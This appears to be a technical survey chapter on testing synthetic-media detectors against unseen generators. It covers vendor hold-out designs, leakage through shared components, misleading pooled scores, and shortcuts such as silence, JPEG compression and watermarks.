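Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a generator has changed. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that one image detector, B-Free, had an accuracy of about 99% at a fixed threshold on four versions of Stable Diffusion, from 1.3 to XL. On Midjourney, its accuracy fell from 98.5% for version 5 to 88.5% for version 6.1 and 77.0% for version 7. PatchCraft, tested at a fixed threshold too, improved from 70.6% to 85.8% over the same three releases. A vendor that claims its detector still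 works after generator updates has to test it on each update. The same caution applies to shared decoders, since Pandey found that a near-identical version of a decoder can miss most of the images that the exact decoder detects.

The effect of a new architecture depends on the detector. In *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), Singh, Nair and colleagues gave the same 4,000 lines of dialogue to three speech generators. Dia2 produces conversation as a continuous stream, Maya1 uses a language model to predict codec tokens, and MeloTTS goes from text to waveform in a single network. The table shows the EERs of three published detectors.

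| Detector | Dia2 | Maya1 | MeloTTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-MesoNet | 27.20% | 35.95% | 17.05% |
| XLS-R-SLS | 7.07% | 17.60% | 27.10% |
| SSL-AASIST | 9.18% | 19.57% | 23.25% |

MeloTTS was the easiest generator for one detector and the hardest for the other two, so an evaluator cannot pick one generator in advance as the worst case.

Detectors usually perform much worse on generators released after the ones they were trained on. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) trained a video detector on the 2024 edition of DeepSpeak, a collection of genuine and fake webcam footage. It caught 98.7% of new fakes made with the same tools, but only 64.2% of those in the April 2025 edition, which used different tools. The false alarm rate rose much less, from 2.7% to 4.2%. The 2025 edition also introduced avatars animated from a single photograph,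 so the drop reflects a new type of fake as well as newer software.

An evaluator who cannot wait for new releases can simulate them by training the detector on older generators and testing it on newer ones. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) describes a benchmark that does this with 36 generators released between 2017 and 2024. The simulation is imperfect if the detector starts from a pretrained model that is newer than the test generators. Garg, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Less is More for Synthetic Speech Detection in the Wild* that the huge collections of unlabelled audio used to train such models may already contain synthetic speech.

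### Leave-one-vendor-out testing

With samples from several vendors, an evaluator can hold out each vendor in turn:

1. Record every generator's vendor, version, release date and components, and the date of each sample. For speech, the components include the acoustic model, the vocoder or codec, and the sampling rate.
2. Group relatives. Generators belong together if they come from one vendor, if they share a trained component, or if one is a fine-tuned copy of another.
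3. Remove one whole group from the training data, from the data used to choose between candidate detectors, and from the data used to set the threshold.
4. Train the detector, then test it on the removed group and on genuine recordings that match the fakes and played no part in training.
5. Put the group back, remove the next one, and repeat until every group has had a turn.
6. Freeze the finished detector and test it on generators released afterwards.

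*IncrementDET* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic music, lists each generator's version, month of release and licence, which is a useful model for the record. Licences can show that generators from different vendors are related. DiffRhythm 1 has its own open licence, but its autoencoder carries a licence from Stability AI, which sells the rival Stable Audio.

Grouping generators by shared design can leave little to hold out. So many published speech generators use a vocoder based on HiFi-GAN that most of them would fall into one group. A workable rule is to group generators that share trained weights, and to record shared designs so that readers can interpret the results.

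The closest published example also comes from music. In *Echoes*, Pascu, Oneata and colleagues (2026) started with 300 genuine songs. They used descriptions of the songs, and sometimes the recordings themselves, to generate 4,468 tracks with 12 vendors' systems, nine of them commercial. Their detector was a simple classifier on top of a frozen XLS-R model. They trained it once on all 12 vendors, then 12 more times, leaving out a different vendor each time. The table compares the EER on each vendor's tracks.

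| Vendor | In training | Left out | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffRhythm | 8.95% | 11.38% | 2.43 |
| Suno | 13.45% | 16.45% | 3.00 |
| Brev | 13.92% | 17.05% | 3.13 |
| Riffusion | 13.89% | 18.57% | 4.68 |
| AceStep | 13.34% | 19.44% | 6.10 |
| SongGen | 12.67% | 20.63% | 7.96 |
| MusicGen | 12.62% | 22.81% | 10.19 |
| Udio | 15.56% | 24.88% | 9.32 |
| ElevenLabs | 16.69% | 25.08% | 8.39 |
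| AudioLDM | 17.39% | 27.48% | 10.09 |
| Stable Audio | 20.50% | 31.09% | 10.59 |
| Mubert | 21.69% | 33.16% | 11.47 |
| Average | 15.06% | 22.33% | 7.27 |

About two-thirds of Mubert's 33.16% was there even when the detector had trained on Mubert, so only the remaining third or so reflects a failure to transfer. Detectors can also transfer poorly to a generator that is easy to detect when it is in the training set. In a similar test on seven generators of talking-face video, *PulseGuard* (2026) measured the AUC, the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine file, where 0.5 is chance. Real3DPortrait had the highest AUC when it was in training, 0.937, but also the largest drop when it was left out, to 0.730.

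This procedure tests a detector trained on many vendors' output. It gives too favourable a result for a method that will be trained on only one vendor's output, because every round trains on 11 vendors. *UniGADD* (2026) measured the effect of withholding more generators, from 3 to 13 at a time, with ten random selections for each number. Accuracy on the withheld generators was 15 points lower with 13 withheld than with 3, and a competing method's accuracy fell by 31 points.

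For a single-vendor detector, the evaluator should reverse the procedure by training on one group and testing on all the others. Garg and colleagues ran both versions with vocoders. They trained detectors on genuine recordings of one speaker and copies rebuilt by one of seven vocoders, then tested them on 12 vocoders and six kinds of recording. The average EER was 9.14% after training on HiFi-GAN alone and 32.37% after training on WaveGlow alone. The detectors trained on six of the seven vocoders together all did worse than the one trained on HiFi-GAN alone.

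That last result conflicts with most of the evidence on varied training data, including *Exploring the Scale and Diversity of Speech Anti-spoofing Datasets* (2026). This may be partly because the 12 test vocoders included HiFi-GAN itself, retrained on other recordings, so the 9.14% doesn't only measure performance on new designs. The spread between 9% and 32% is more useful to a vendor, because it shows that whether one generator is enough depends heavily on which generator it is. A vendor can find out only by testing the detector on other generators.

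### How related generators leak into the test

Leakage occurs when information about a supposedly held-out generator reaches the detector before the test. The most obvious cause is a component that the held-out generator shares with a generator used in training. ASVspoof 5 had a mild form of this problem, since half of its evaluation attacks were related to attacks in the development data.

Vendors rarely publish their generators' components, but an evaluator can look for signs in the output that two generators are related. Pascu and colleagues trained a second classifier to name the vendor of each synthetic track. It attributed 26% of Brev's segments to Suno and 27% of Suno's to Brev, more than twice the rate of confusion between any other pair. Leaving either one out of the detector's training data raised the EER by only about 3 points, presumably because the other stayed in. Brev calls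 its model "v4.5 Pro" and Suno has a version called "v4.5+", which may be a coincidence. Even so, the two belong in one group. Holding out both would show how well the detector handles them when it has trained on neither.

Training on one generator does not always help a detector recognise a related one. The score on Stable Audio fell by more than 10 points when it was left out of training, even though DiffRhythm, whose autoencoder is under Stability AI's licence, remained in. Holding out related generators together guards against inflated scores, though some of the groupings will prove unnecessary.

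Fine-tuned descendants are harder to identify, because the vendor may sell them under a new name. Shin, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems*, fine-tuned the acoustic model of the speech generator F5-TTS to make its output more like real speech, and kept its vocoder fixed. All three detectors they tried did worse on the fine-tuned version, though part of the difference came from loudness. One detector's EER on a set of audiobook recordings rose from 15.46% to 19.42%.

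They then continued training that detector on speech from the fine-tuned version only, using a different set of recordings. Its EER on the audiobook set fell to 7.46% for the fine-tuned version and to 5.92% for the original F5-TTS. The two systems have the same vocoder and nearly the same acoustic model, so it would be a mistake to report the 5.92% as transfer to an unseen generator, even though this second round of training used no files from the original.

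Combining public datasets can also put related generators in both the training and test data. *An Initial Study of Physiological Markers for Deepfake Speech Detection* (2026) pools several collections and acknowledges that the same generators may appear in both sets, because some of the collections do not identify them. If a file's generator is unknown, it is safest to leave the file out of any test of performance on new generators.

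A vendor can change the model behind its service without announcing it, which can make even a careful record of model versions wrong. Suppose a researcher collects training samples in March and May, believing they all come from version 2, but the vendor switched the service to version 3 in April. The May samples come from version 3, so a later test on version 3 is no longer a held-out test. If the vendor instead announces a new version while the service still runs the old one, the researcher may report success on a version the detector was never tested on.

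*FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) presents a way to detect such changes in image generators from the images alone. The vendor first gives an auditor honest access to a named model. The auditor collects 100,000 images for training and 10,000 more for setting a threshold. FARE divides each image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and scores each square by how little it resembles the named model's output. The image's score is the average of its ten highest square scores. FARE learns where the boundary lies from altered copies of the model's own images, including blurred, noisy and compressed ones, and uses no images from other generators in training.

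Yao and Juarez set the threshold to reject 1% of the named model's own images. FARE then detected an average of 92.56% of images after a swap between versions of Stable Diffusion, and 85.85% after the hardest swap, from version 1.4 to 1.5. Changes to a single model's settings can be even harder to detect. When Stable Diffusion 2.1 used 10 denoising steps instead of 20, FARE detected 80.86% of the images.

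FARE is more accurate when it averages scores over several images, and an evaluator usually has many from a service. With wrongful rejections limited to 0.1%, it detected 62.39% of version swaps from one image and 98.27% from the average score of five. But Yao and Juarez did not test a commercial service, because they could not verify which version it was running. FARE also cannot distinguish a new model from a harmless change in processing, such as different compression. This matters less in a detector evaluation than in an audit, because either change is a reason to label the new samples separately.

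### Why some decoders' traces transfer

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening*, offer an explanation for uneven transfer, based on how decoders build a waveform. A decoder starts with a slow sequence of features and speeds it up in several layers. A layer with stride *s* inserts *s* − 1 zeros between neighbouring values and then applies a learned filter *h*. If the layer's input contains a constant part μ, that part contributes

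μ × *G*(*r*), where *G*(*r*) = *h*(*r*) + *h*(*r* + *s*) + *h*(*r* + 2*s*) + …

to the output at position *r* within each block of *s* values. Unless these sums happen to be equal for every *r*, the output repeats every *s* values, which adds a faint tone at the layer's input rate and possibly at multiples of it.

OpenVoice, for example, produces 22,050 values per second, and its last two layers each double the rate. The first of these therefore receives 22,050 ÷ 4 = 5,512.5 values per second, and a trace may appear at 5,512.5 Hz. Two vendors' separately trained decoders can leave traces at the same frequencies if they have the same output rate and strides. The learned filters and any later processing determine how strong the traces are. Sampling rates and strides are worth recording along with the name of the vocoder.

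Liu and Liu built a very small detector that measures 23 such frequencies, general features of the spectrum, and how the spectrum changes over time. They intended it as a low-compute first filter that passes suspicious recordings to a larger detector. They trained it on seven generators from the SpeechFake collection, and its EER on new recordings from those seven was 0.021%. They then retrained it seven times, leaving out one generator each time.

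| Generator left out | EER |
|---|---|
| CosyVoice | 0.014% |
| Tortoise | 0.288% |
| Fish-Speech | 1.046% |
| ParlerTTS | 3.245% |
| StyleTTS2 | 3.845% |
| OpenVoice | 5.065% |
| MeloTTS | 6.747% |
| Average | 2.893% |

These results are good for the field, but the average EER is still about 140 times the EER on familiar generators. The worst EER is almost 500 times the best.

Liu and Liu also tested the original detector, without retraining it or changing its threshold, on 200 clips from each of four more generators. It caught 99.5% of the clips from CosyVoice2, 90.0% from VibeVoice, 89.0% from Chatterbox and 82.5% from Qwen3-TTS. The 95% interval for Qwen3-TTS is about 77 to 87%, so the gap from CosyVoice2 is not due to chance.

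CosyVoice2 and Qwen3-TTS both come from Alibaba, and the training data included the first CosyVoice. CosyVoice2 is therefore an unseen generator only in the weakest sense, as a new version of one in the training data. The detector did worse on Qwen3-TTS than on either of the two generators from other companies, so a shared vendor is only a rough guide to similarity. The relationship with CosyVoice may not fully explain the 99.5%, because the detector that had never trained on CosyVoice separated it from real speech almost perfectly.

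Four larger neural detectors trained on the same data caught 94 to 100% of the clips from each of the four generators. They also flagged 9 to 28% of genuine recordings from a new source, compared with 1.6% for the small detector. So their higher catch rates may come as much from labeling unfamiliar audio as synthetic more often as from better transfer.

### Why a pooled score misleads

Suppose 80% of the fakes in a test come from the vendor whose output the detector trained on, and it catches 99.5% of them. It catches 82% of the rest. The pooled catch rate is

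0.8 × 99.5% + 0.2 × 82% = 79.6% + 16.4% = 96%.

Suppose 80% of the fakes in a test set come from the vendor whose generator was used to train the detector, and the detector catches 99.5% of those and 82% of the rest. It catches 96% overall, but that figure mostly reflects the mix of files. If the two groups were the same size, the same detector would catch 90.75%. The 82% is also an average, so it can hide poor detection of one vendor's fakes. If the remaining fakes come equally from four other vendors, the detector might catch 96%, 92%, 85% and 55% of each vendor's fakes, respectively.

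| Summary | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| All files pooled | 96.0% |
| Average of the five vendors | 85.5% |
| Average of the four held-out vendors | 82.0% |
| Worst held-out vendor | 55.0% |

An evaluation should report the result for every generator, the equally weighted average over held-out generators, and the worst case. The average indicates what to expect from a typical new generator. The worst case matters more if attackers can choose their tools, since they will tend to switch to the generator whose output the detector misses most often.

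A commercial detector's miss rate can vary widely from one generator to another. In *MUSEBENCH* (2026), a test on synthetic music, Ircam Amplify's detector missed none of the tracks from Suno but 93.2% of those from Riffusion. Resemble AI's detector missed 85.2% of Suno tracks and 9.4% of those from AudioLDM2. A buyer who tested only on Suno would overrate Ircam Amplify's detector and underrate Resemble AI's.

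Pooled scores also hide weaknesses in speech detectors. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) reports that a detector tested on 138 attacks was 94.5% accurate overall, but only 83.7% accurate on systems that use a language model to generate speech and 84.7% on diffusion systems. Language-model systems are now the most common kind of open-source speech generator, so a typical user might get accuracy closer to 84% than to 94.5%.

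The lowest score among many generators is partly bad luck, especially when some generators contribute only a few clips. Each generator's result should therefore include the number of clips and a confidence interval. Testing a second batch of clips from the lowest-scoring generator will show whether the detector really does poorly on it.

### Generators are the sample

An evaluator with 100,000 clips from ten generators has a sample of only ten generators. More clips from those ten would make the catch rate for each more precise, but would add almost no information about the catch rate on an eleventh.

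To put a number on this, the evaluator first has to define failure, for example as catching less than 90% of a generator's fakes at the chosen threshold. Let *p* be the share of future generators on which the detector would fail. If the ten test generators were a random draw from those to come, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)^10. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper 95% bound:

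*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

A perfect record on ten held-out generators is still consistent with failure on up to about a quarter of new ones. One failure in ten raises that limit to 39%. Lowering it to 10% would require a perfect record on 29 generators, and lowering it to 5% would require 59.

The real uncertainty is larger, because nobody can randomly sample generators that don't exist yet. Evaluators test what they can download or afford, and future generators may use methods that no current product uses. Related generators also provide less independent evidence. If the ten generators fall into four groups, and the detector succeeds or fails on each group as a whole, the evidence is closer to four results than ten, and the bound rises to 53%.

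The EERs for left-out vendors in the *Echoes* table have a standard deviation of 6.3 points. If the 12 vendors are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval is about 18 to 26% for the average EER and about 8 to 37% for a single new vendor. Repeating the experiment with different genuine songs changed each vendor's result by only 1 to 2 points, so error bars based on those repeats would greatly understate the uncertainty about the next vendor. These intervals are rough because the 12 detectors shared most of their training data, but a more careful calculation would be unlikely to make the range for a new vendor narrow.

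With a fixed budget, it is better to buy a few hundred clips from each of many unrelated generators than thousands from a few. Two hundred clips were enough to show that Liu and Liu's detector had a problem with Qwen3-TTS.

### What to ask of a cooperating vendor

With a vendor's own samples, you can test whether a detector works on that vendor's new voices and new versions, but not whether it works on other vendors' generators. How much you can learn within that limit depends on the terms of the agreement.

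The vendor should label every file with the exact model version, the processing settings and the date, and give notice before changing the model or settings. Yao and Juarez's procedure relies on such a contract, which specifies both the saved model and the steps that turn its output into a finished image. Ordinary access often comes with much less information. Two of the 12 vendors in *Echoes*, Mubert and Udio, do not say publicly which model their service runs.

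Samples should cover several versions of the product, including retired ones. An evaluator can then train a detector on early versions, test it on later ones, and measure how quickly its performance falls. Fakes made with a retired model remain in circulation, but the vendor may be the only party that can still produce new samples from it.

The evaluator should choose the texts and voices for the samples reserved for testing, because a vendor could otherwise pick clips that its detector handles well. The detector's developers should not receive these files until the test is over, even if they work for the same vendor. Reserving samples need not delay protection against a new model. When samples of an unreleased version arrive, the developers can run the frozen detector on them, record the result and start training on them the same day. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) followed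 the same order, testing a detector exported on 15 April on images that competitors generated between May and July.

Finally, the evaluator needs the right to publish failures, by generator and version, without the vendor's approval. If a vendor can veto a bad result, readers cannot tell whether a lack of reported failures means that the detector works. The agreement should also let the evaluator share the test files, so that others can check disputed results and run later detectors on the same test. *IncrementDET* releases its generated audio only where the generator's terms permit it.

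## Separating generator artifacts from recording and file differences

A detector that fails on a held-out generator may have learned a shortcut, such as silence, loudness, compression, sampling rate, speaker or subject matter, rather than overfitted to the old vendor's artifacts. A detector that succeeds may be relying on the same kind of shortcut.

In *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) describe deliberately using sampling rate as a shortcut in ImageCLEF 2026, a public contest. The organisers' reference recordings were all sampled at 16 kHz, but 1,440 of the 11,520 test files were not. The team labelled all 1,440 as fake, assuming that other teams had not converted their generators' output. Their entry caught every fake the other teams had made. This result is weak evidence that the detector had learned signs common to synthetic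 speech, because the rule works without analysing any sound. The team could not measure how much the rule had contributed because the organisers kept the labels private.

### Silence in ASVspoof 2019

The best-known shortcut for detectors of synthetic speech is the length of the silence at the start and end of a recording. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues found in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) that genuine recordings in the ASVspoof 2019 data tended to have longer silences there than the fakes. Developers of text-to-speech systems usually trim silence from their training recordings, so the systems learn to produce speech immediately.

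Müller and colleagues trained a small network to detect fake speech using only the length of each file's opening silence, and its equal error rate (EER) was 15.1%. A larger detector trained on the complete recordings had an EER of 7.35% on the original test files and 35.32% after they trimmed the silence from those files, although the generators were the same in both tests. If a new vendor had supplied the trimmed files, an evaluator could easily have blamed the new generator for the increase.

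Silence can also contain legitimate evidence. Müller and colleagues point out that a genuine recording has faint background noise, which a generator may not reproduce well. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes an extreme case in which some generators fill pauses with exact zeros. The zeros come from the generator, but anyone can hide them by adding a little noise, so a detector should not depend on them.

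Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, separately measured the effects of trimming silence from the training files and from the test files. They trained a small classifier on the output of each of the 12 layers of WavLM, a pretrained speech model. They did this with and without the silence at the start and end of each file, then tested every classifier both ways. For classifiers trained on untrimmed files, trimming only the test files raised the EER by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer.

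The effect of trimming also varied by attack, raising the EER by roughly 17 to 24 points on A10 but lowering it slightly on A17. Differences in silence can therefore look like differences in how well a detector transfers between generators. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) offers a way to check for this with a component that scores only the lengths of silences. On speech from one pairing of the Tacotron 2 acoustic model with the WaveRNN vocoder, this component gave strong evidence of a fake, while the components designed to find real artifacts gave little.

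### Compression and size in GenImage

The GenImage dataset is widely used to test whether detectors transfer between image generators. Its real photographs are JPEG files of many sizes, while its synthetic images are uncompressed PNG files in a few fixed sizes. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) tested whether detectors had learned these differences.

Compressing the synthetic images made detectors miss far more of them, even when the compression was mild. This result is ambiguous, because compression may have destroyed the generators' artifacts. Compressing real photographs, which have no such artifacts, avoids this ambiguity. A detector trained on Midjourney images correctly classified as real 80.5% of photographs from a collection stored without compression, 94.8% after mild compression and 100% after heavy compression. It had evidently learned to treat compression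 as a sign of a real photograph.

Detectors also made more mistakes on real photographs that were close in size to the synthetic images they had trained on. Grommelt and colleagues therefore retrained detectors on real and synthetic images of similar size and the same JPEG quality. Matching the images this way cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000 but raised average accuracy across GenImage's generators from 71.7% to 82.7% for one detector design and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another. They also compressed the synthetic test images for the new detectors, so the gain does not come from training alone.

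Although average accuracy rose, accuracy on Wukong fell by about 7 points for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion. Both generators make 512 by 512 pixel images, so the old detectors could partly recognise Wukong images by their size. The shortcuts in GenImage had exaggerated transfer between these two generators, although they had made transfer between most generators look worse than it could be.

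Subject matter can cause the same problem, for example if the real images are mostly street scenes and the synthetic ones mostly portraits. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) reduces this risk by testing on synthetic images generated from descriptions of the real ones.

Some developers train speech detectors on genuine speech that they have rebuilt with a neural codec and labelled as synthetic. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) concludes that this teaches detectors to associate codec traces with fakes, which may make them flag genuine compressed speech as fake.

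### Watermarks and voices

A vendor can add a shortcut to its own samples by watermarking them. In *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus (2026) trained two versions of AASIST on ASVspoof 2019 data. The versions differed only in whether the synthetic training files had PerTh, the watermark that Resemble AI's Chatterbox generator adds by default. The table gives both versions' EERs.

| Genuine test files | Synthetic test files | Trained on unmarked fakes | Trained on marked fakes |
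|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | Marked | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| Unmarked | Unmarked | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Marked | Unmarked | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| Marked | Marked | 12.9% | 17.4% |

Both rows use the same generators and differ only in the watermark. A test on the vendor's ordinary, watermarked output would resemble the first row, where the second detector looks almost perfect. A test on another vendor's unmarked output would resemble the second row, where the detector's 31.2% error rate would look like a failure to transfer between generators.

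Müller and Debus found the same weakness in a commercial detector. Adding the PerTh watermark to 100 genuine English clips raised its false alarm rate from 4% to 13%. The company confirmed that the detector's training data contained a lot of speech with this watermark. But the detector still caught nearly all the fakes they tested, with or without the watermark, so it had learned synthesis artifacts as well as the watermark shortcut.

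The remedy is to train on marked and unmarked copies of both genuine and synthetic files. This lowered the EER on unmarked files from 31.2% to 14.4%, close to that of the detector trained without the watermark. The experiments did not cover SynthID, but anyone who trains on a vendor's watermarked samples should make the same check.

Voices are another possible shortcut, because a text-to-speech product often has a recognisable default voice. *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection* (2026) warns that a detector may learn that voice instead of traces of synthesis. The direct evidence for this is less convincing than for silence or watermarks. Dar and Ross (2026), in *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors*, converted 500 genuine recordings to other voices and found much larger score changes in the half that their measure had marked as sensitive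 to the speaker. But voice conversion also makes a recording synthetic, so a good detector's score should change. Their measure also tends to be highest for files near the decision threshold, where any edit has a large effect.

### Traces of the decoder in unedited pixels

A detector can also respond to a real artifact that has little to do with the faked part of the file. Nebioglu and colleagues tested this with inpainting, which leaves the autoencoder's traces even in the unedited parts of a photograph. After each edit, they copied the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited region. This removed the autoencoder's traces from the background without changing the generated content.

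The dataset contains 30,000 sets of three images: a real photograph, an inpainted version, and a copy of the inpainted version with the original background restored. The photographs came from four collections, including faces and street scenes, and the inpainting came from three generators. All the files went through the same JPEG processing, to remove the kind of shortcut found in GenImage. The table gives each detector's accuracy at telling edited images from real ones, where 50% is chance. The last two detectors are commercial services, each tested on 1,000 images.

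| Detector | Ordinary inpainting | Original background restored |
|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% |
| Hive Moderation | 91.4% | 54.8% |
| Sightengine | 92.6% | 55.5% |

B-Free did best, but it also fell to 56% on images where the edit covered at most a fifth of the picture. These made up about three-quarters of all the images.

To find the cause, Nebioglu and colleagues varied the foreground and background separately and recorded how often Corvi2023 called each version fake.

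| Image | Called fake |
|---|---|
| Real photograph | 1% |
| Real photograph passed through the autoencoder | 91% |
| Ordinary inpainting | 89% |
| Original foreground, inpainted background | 88% |
| Generated foreground, original background | 11% |

Removing all the generated content made almost no difference, while removing the decoder's traces from the background made the detector miss most of the edits. The edits were small, with a median of about 4% of the image, but they did contain useful evidence. When Nebioglu and colleagues showed Corvi2023 only the edited region, its accuracy was about 75% whether or not they had restored the background. The detector made little use of that evidence when it had the whole image.

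The same detector also flagged only 10% of images from RePaint, an inpainting generator that works directly on pixels and preserves the background. Restoring the background in images from the old generators produced nearly the same failure, so the low rate may not be due to RePaint's different design. According to Nebioglu and colleagues, widely used tools, including Photoshop's Generative Fill, already preserve the background. Two vendors could therefore use the same generator and get very different detection rates because of how their products assemble the final image.

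### Changing one property at a time

Swapping backgrounds is an intervention, in which researchers change one property of a file and measure the effect on a detector. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) propose a systematic way to do this for speech in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*. They distinguish artifacts inherent in synthesis, such as a vocoder's phase errors, from by-products of a particular production process, such as short silences or a typical peak volume. They treat telephone lines and codecs separately because these can affect both real and synthetic speech.

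Under their definition, a detector has learned a shortcut if the by-product is associated with the real or fake label in the training data and the detector's internal representation depends on it. They check for the association by measuring eleven properties of every file, including its silences and volume, and comparing the distributions for genuine and synthetic speech.

To check for dependence, they take a trained detector and find the threshold that gives the lowest detection cost, a weighted combination of missed fakes and false alarms, on unmodified test files. They then change one property of those files, such as the silence or the volume, while keeping the detector, the threshold and the original synthesis fixed. The result is the relative change in cost:

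δ = (cost after the change − cost before) ÷ cost before.

Rubio and colleagues make each change first to the fakes alone and then to all the files. The table compares two XLS-R detectors, both trained on ASVspoof 2019 data, when the researchers added four seconds of digital silence to the end of each fake. The second detector's training included noise, echo, simulated codecs and randomly trimmed silence. A δ of 1 means the cost has doubled.

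| | Without silence trimming in training | With silence trimming in training |
|---|---|---|
| Cost on unmodified files | 0.004 | 0.203 |
| δ | +43.73 | +0.39 |
| Approximate cost after the change | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The added silence contains no speech and leaves the generator's traces in the original audio intact, so the first detector's rise in cost is good evidence that it relied on silence for its excellent score. But δ exaggerates the contrast between the detectors because the first one's cost started so close to zero. The second detector still had the higher cost after the change, so the result doesn't show that it is more accurate on these files.

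Adding the silence at the start gave the first detector an even larger δ of +63.73. This result is harder to interpret because the detectors take only about four seconds of audio. If Rubio and colleagues added the silence before shortening the files, almost no speech would have remained.

A GSM telephone codec raised the cost by similar proportions for both detectors, with a δ of +0.81 for the first and +0.68 for the second. Rubio and colleagues interpret this as an ordinary effect of new recording conditions, not as a shortcut. Removing all sound below 2 kHz from every file harmed both detectors much more, but it also removes much of the evidence of synthesis, so the large δ doesn't show that they relied on a shortcut.

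It helps to report the EER alongside the errors at the old threshold. Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, trained three detectors on ASVspoof 5 and replaced most of each detector's internal representation of pauses with an average genuine pause. One detector's missed-fake rate at the old threshold rose from 4.06% to 99.99%, but its EER rose only to 5.08%. The replacement had pushed nearly all its scores towards "genuine" without greatly changing their order, so the detector could still separate real speech from fake without the original pauses. Another detector's missed-fake rate at the old threshold rose only from 5.26% to 5.50%.

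### Pairing each generator with several kinds of genuine speech

Most transfer tests change the generator but keep one collection of genuine recordings. Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, propose varying both by pairing every generator with every collection of genuine speech and calculating a separate EER for each pairing. Their 164 sets of synthetic speech, each from one generator, and nine genuine collections give 1,476 EERs for each detector.

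The table shows results on five of the nine collections for Wav2Vec-SCL, the best of the three detectors tested. The average covers all 164 generators, and the highest EER comes from the hardest generator.

| Genuine speech | Average EER | Highest EER |
|---|---|---|
| Read news sentences (VCTK) | 1% | 31% |
| Clean audiobooks | 3% | 43% |
| Social media | 8% | 65% |
| Interviews (AV-Deepfake-1M) | 12% | 72% |
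| Meetings, distant microphone | 14% | 90% |

The fakes are the same in every row, so changing only the genuine speech raises the average EER from 1% to 14%. A vendor could make the same detector look excellent or mediocre by choosing which genuine recordings to test it on. The 1% may be especially optimistic, because the detector was trained on ASVspoof 2019, whose genuine speech also comes from VCTK.

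The full grid is more informative than these summaries. If a detector has high EERs with one genuine collection across all generators, the problem is probably the recordings, whereas high EERs on one generator across all genuine collections suggest a problem with that generator. But the method leaves the fakes in their original recording conditions, so a detector can still separate a noisy meeting from clean synthetic speech by the noise rather than by generator artifacts.

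In *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025) regrouped the Wav2Vec-SCL results by the type of genuine speech and the release year of the fakes. Errors were fairly low for fakes released up to 2022, but for those from 2024 they rose sharply with almost every type of genuine speech. Speech from meetings, interviews and social media was harder to classify than read speech. Berisha and colleagues conclude that newer generators no longer leave some of the artifacts detectors learned to find, and that detectors should not decide high-stakes cases by themselves.

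The increase in 2024 is clear, but its cause is less clear because each year's fakes come from different datasets, which also differ in file processing and speakers. *Harder or Different?* (2024) examines whether unfamiliar fakes are harder to detect in general or just different from those used in training. It attributes the drop in performance on the ASVspoof 2021 deepfake data almost entirely to the fakes being different. That data came from several sources, so the recordings could differ as well as the generators. A single source can also dominate an average. *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (2026) found that detectors caught fake sound effects more accurately than fake speech, then traced most of the gap to one unfamiliar source of audio.

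Berisha and colleagues also argue that developers can never collect enough data, because every new device, codec, language or generator can be combined with all the others. Eight factors with five settings each give 5^8, or 390,625, combinations. This number matters most if a detector's success on one combination does little to predict its success on others. If the effects of the factors added up, 33 tests would be enough to predict the results for every combination, with one test for the baseline and one for each of the four alternative settings of each factor (1 + 8 × 4). Evaluators therefore need to know whether the effects add up.

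### A two-by-two test

The smallest useful test crosses two generators with two recording conditions. The evaluator synthesizes the same sentences in matching voices with the old and new generators and collects genuine recordings of those sentences. The evaluator then puts every file, genuine or synthetic, through both conditions, such as studio quality and a telephone line. The EERs below are invented.

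| Invented detector | Old generator, old conditions | New generator, old conditions | Old generator, new conditions | New generator, new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 24% | 6% | 26% |
| B | 4% | 6% | 24% | 26% |
| C | 4% | 6% | 6% | 26% |

A developer who tested only the first and last combinations would see the same increase for all three detectors, from 4% to 26%. The middle columns reveal different causes. For detector A, the new generator alone adds 20 points and the new conditions add 2. For detector B, it is the other way round. Each change alone adds only 2 points for detector C, so the two together should give 8%, but the EER is 26%. The extra 18 points are the interaction:

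interaction = (new generator, new conditions) − (new generator, old conditions) − (old generator, new conditions) + (old generator, old conditions).

For detector C, this is 26 − 6 − 6 + 4 = 18. For A and B, it is zero.

An interaction like this could arise if the old generator left traces at low frequencies and the new one only at high frequencies. A detector that had learned both kinds of trace would do well on either generator in studio-quality audio. The telephone line would remove the high frequencies, which contain the new generator's only traces.

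The three detectors also need different training data. Detector A needs data from more generators. Detector B needs data from more varied recording conditions, and more samples from other vendors would help it little. Detector C may need examples of new generators under the new conditions, since neither kind of data alone would include the combination it fails on.

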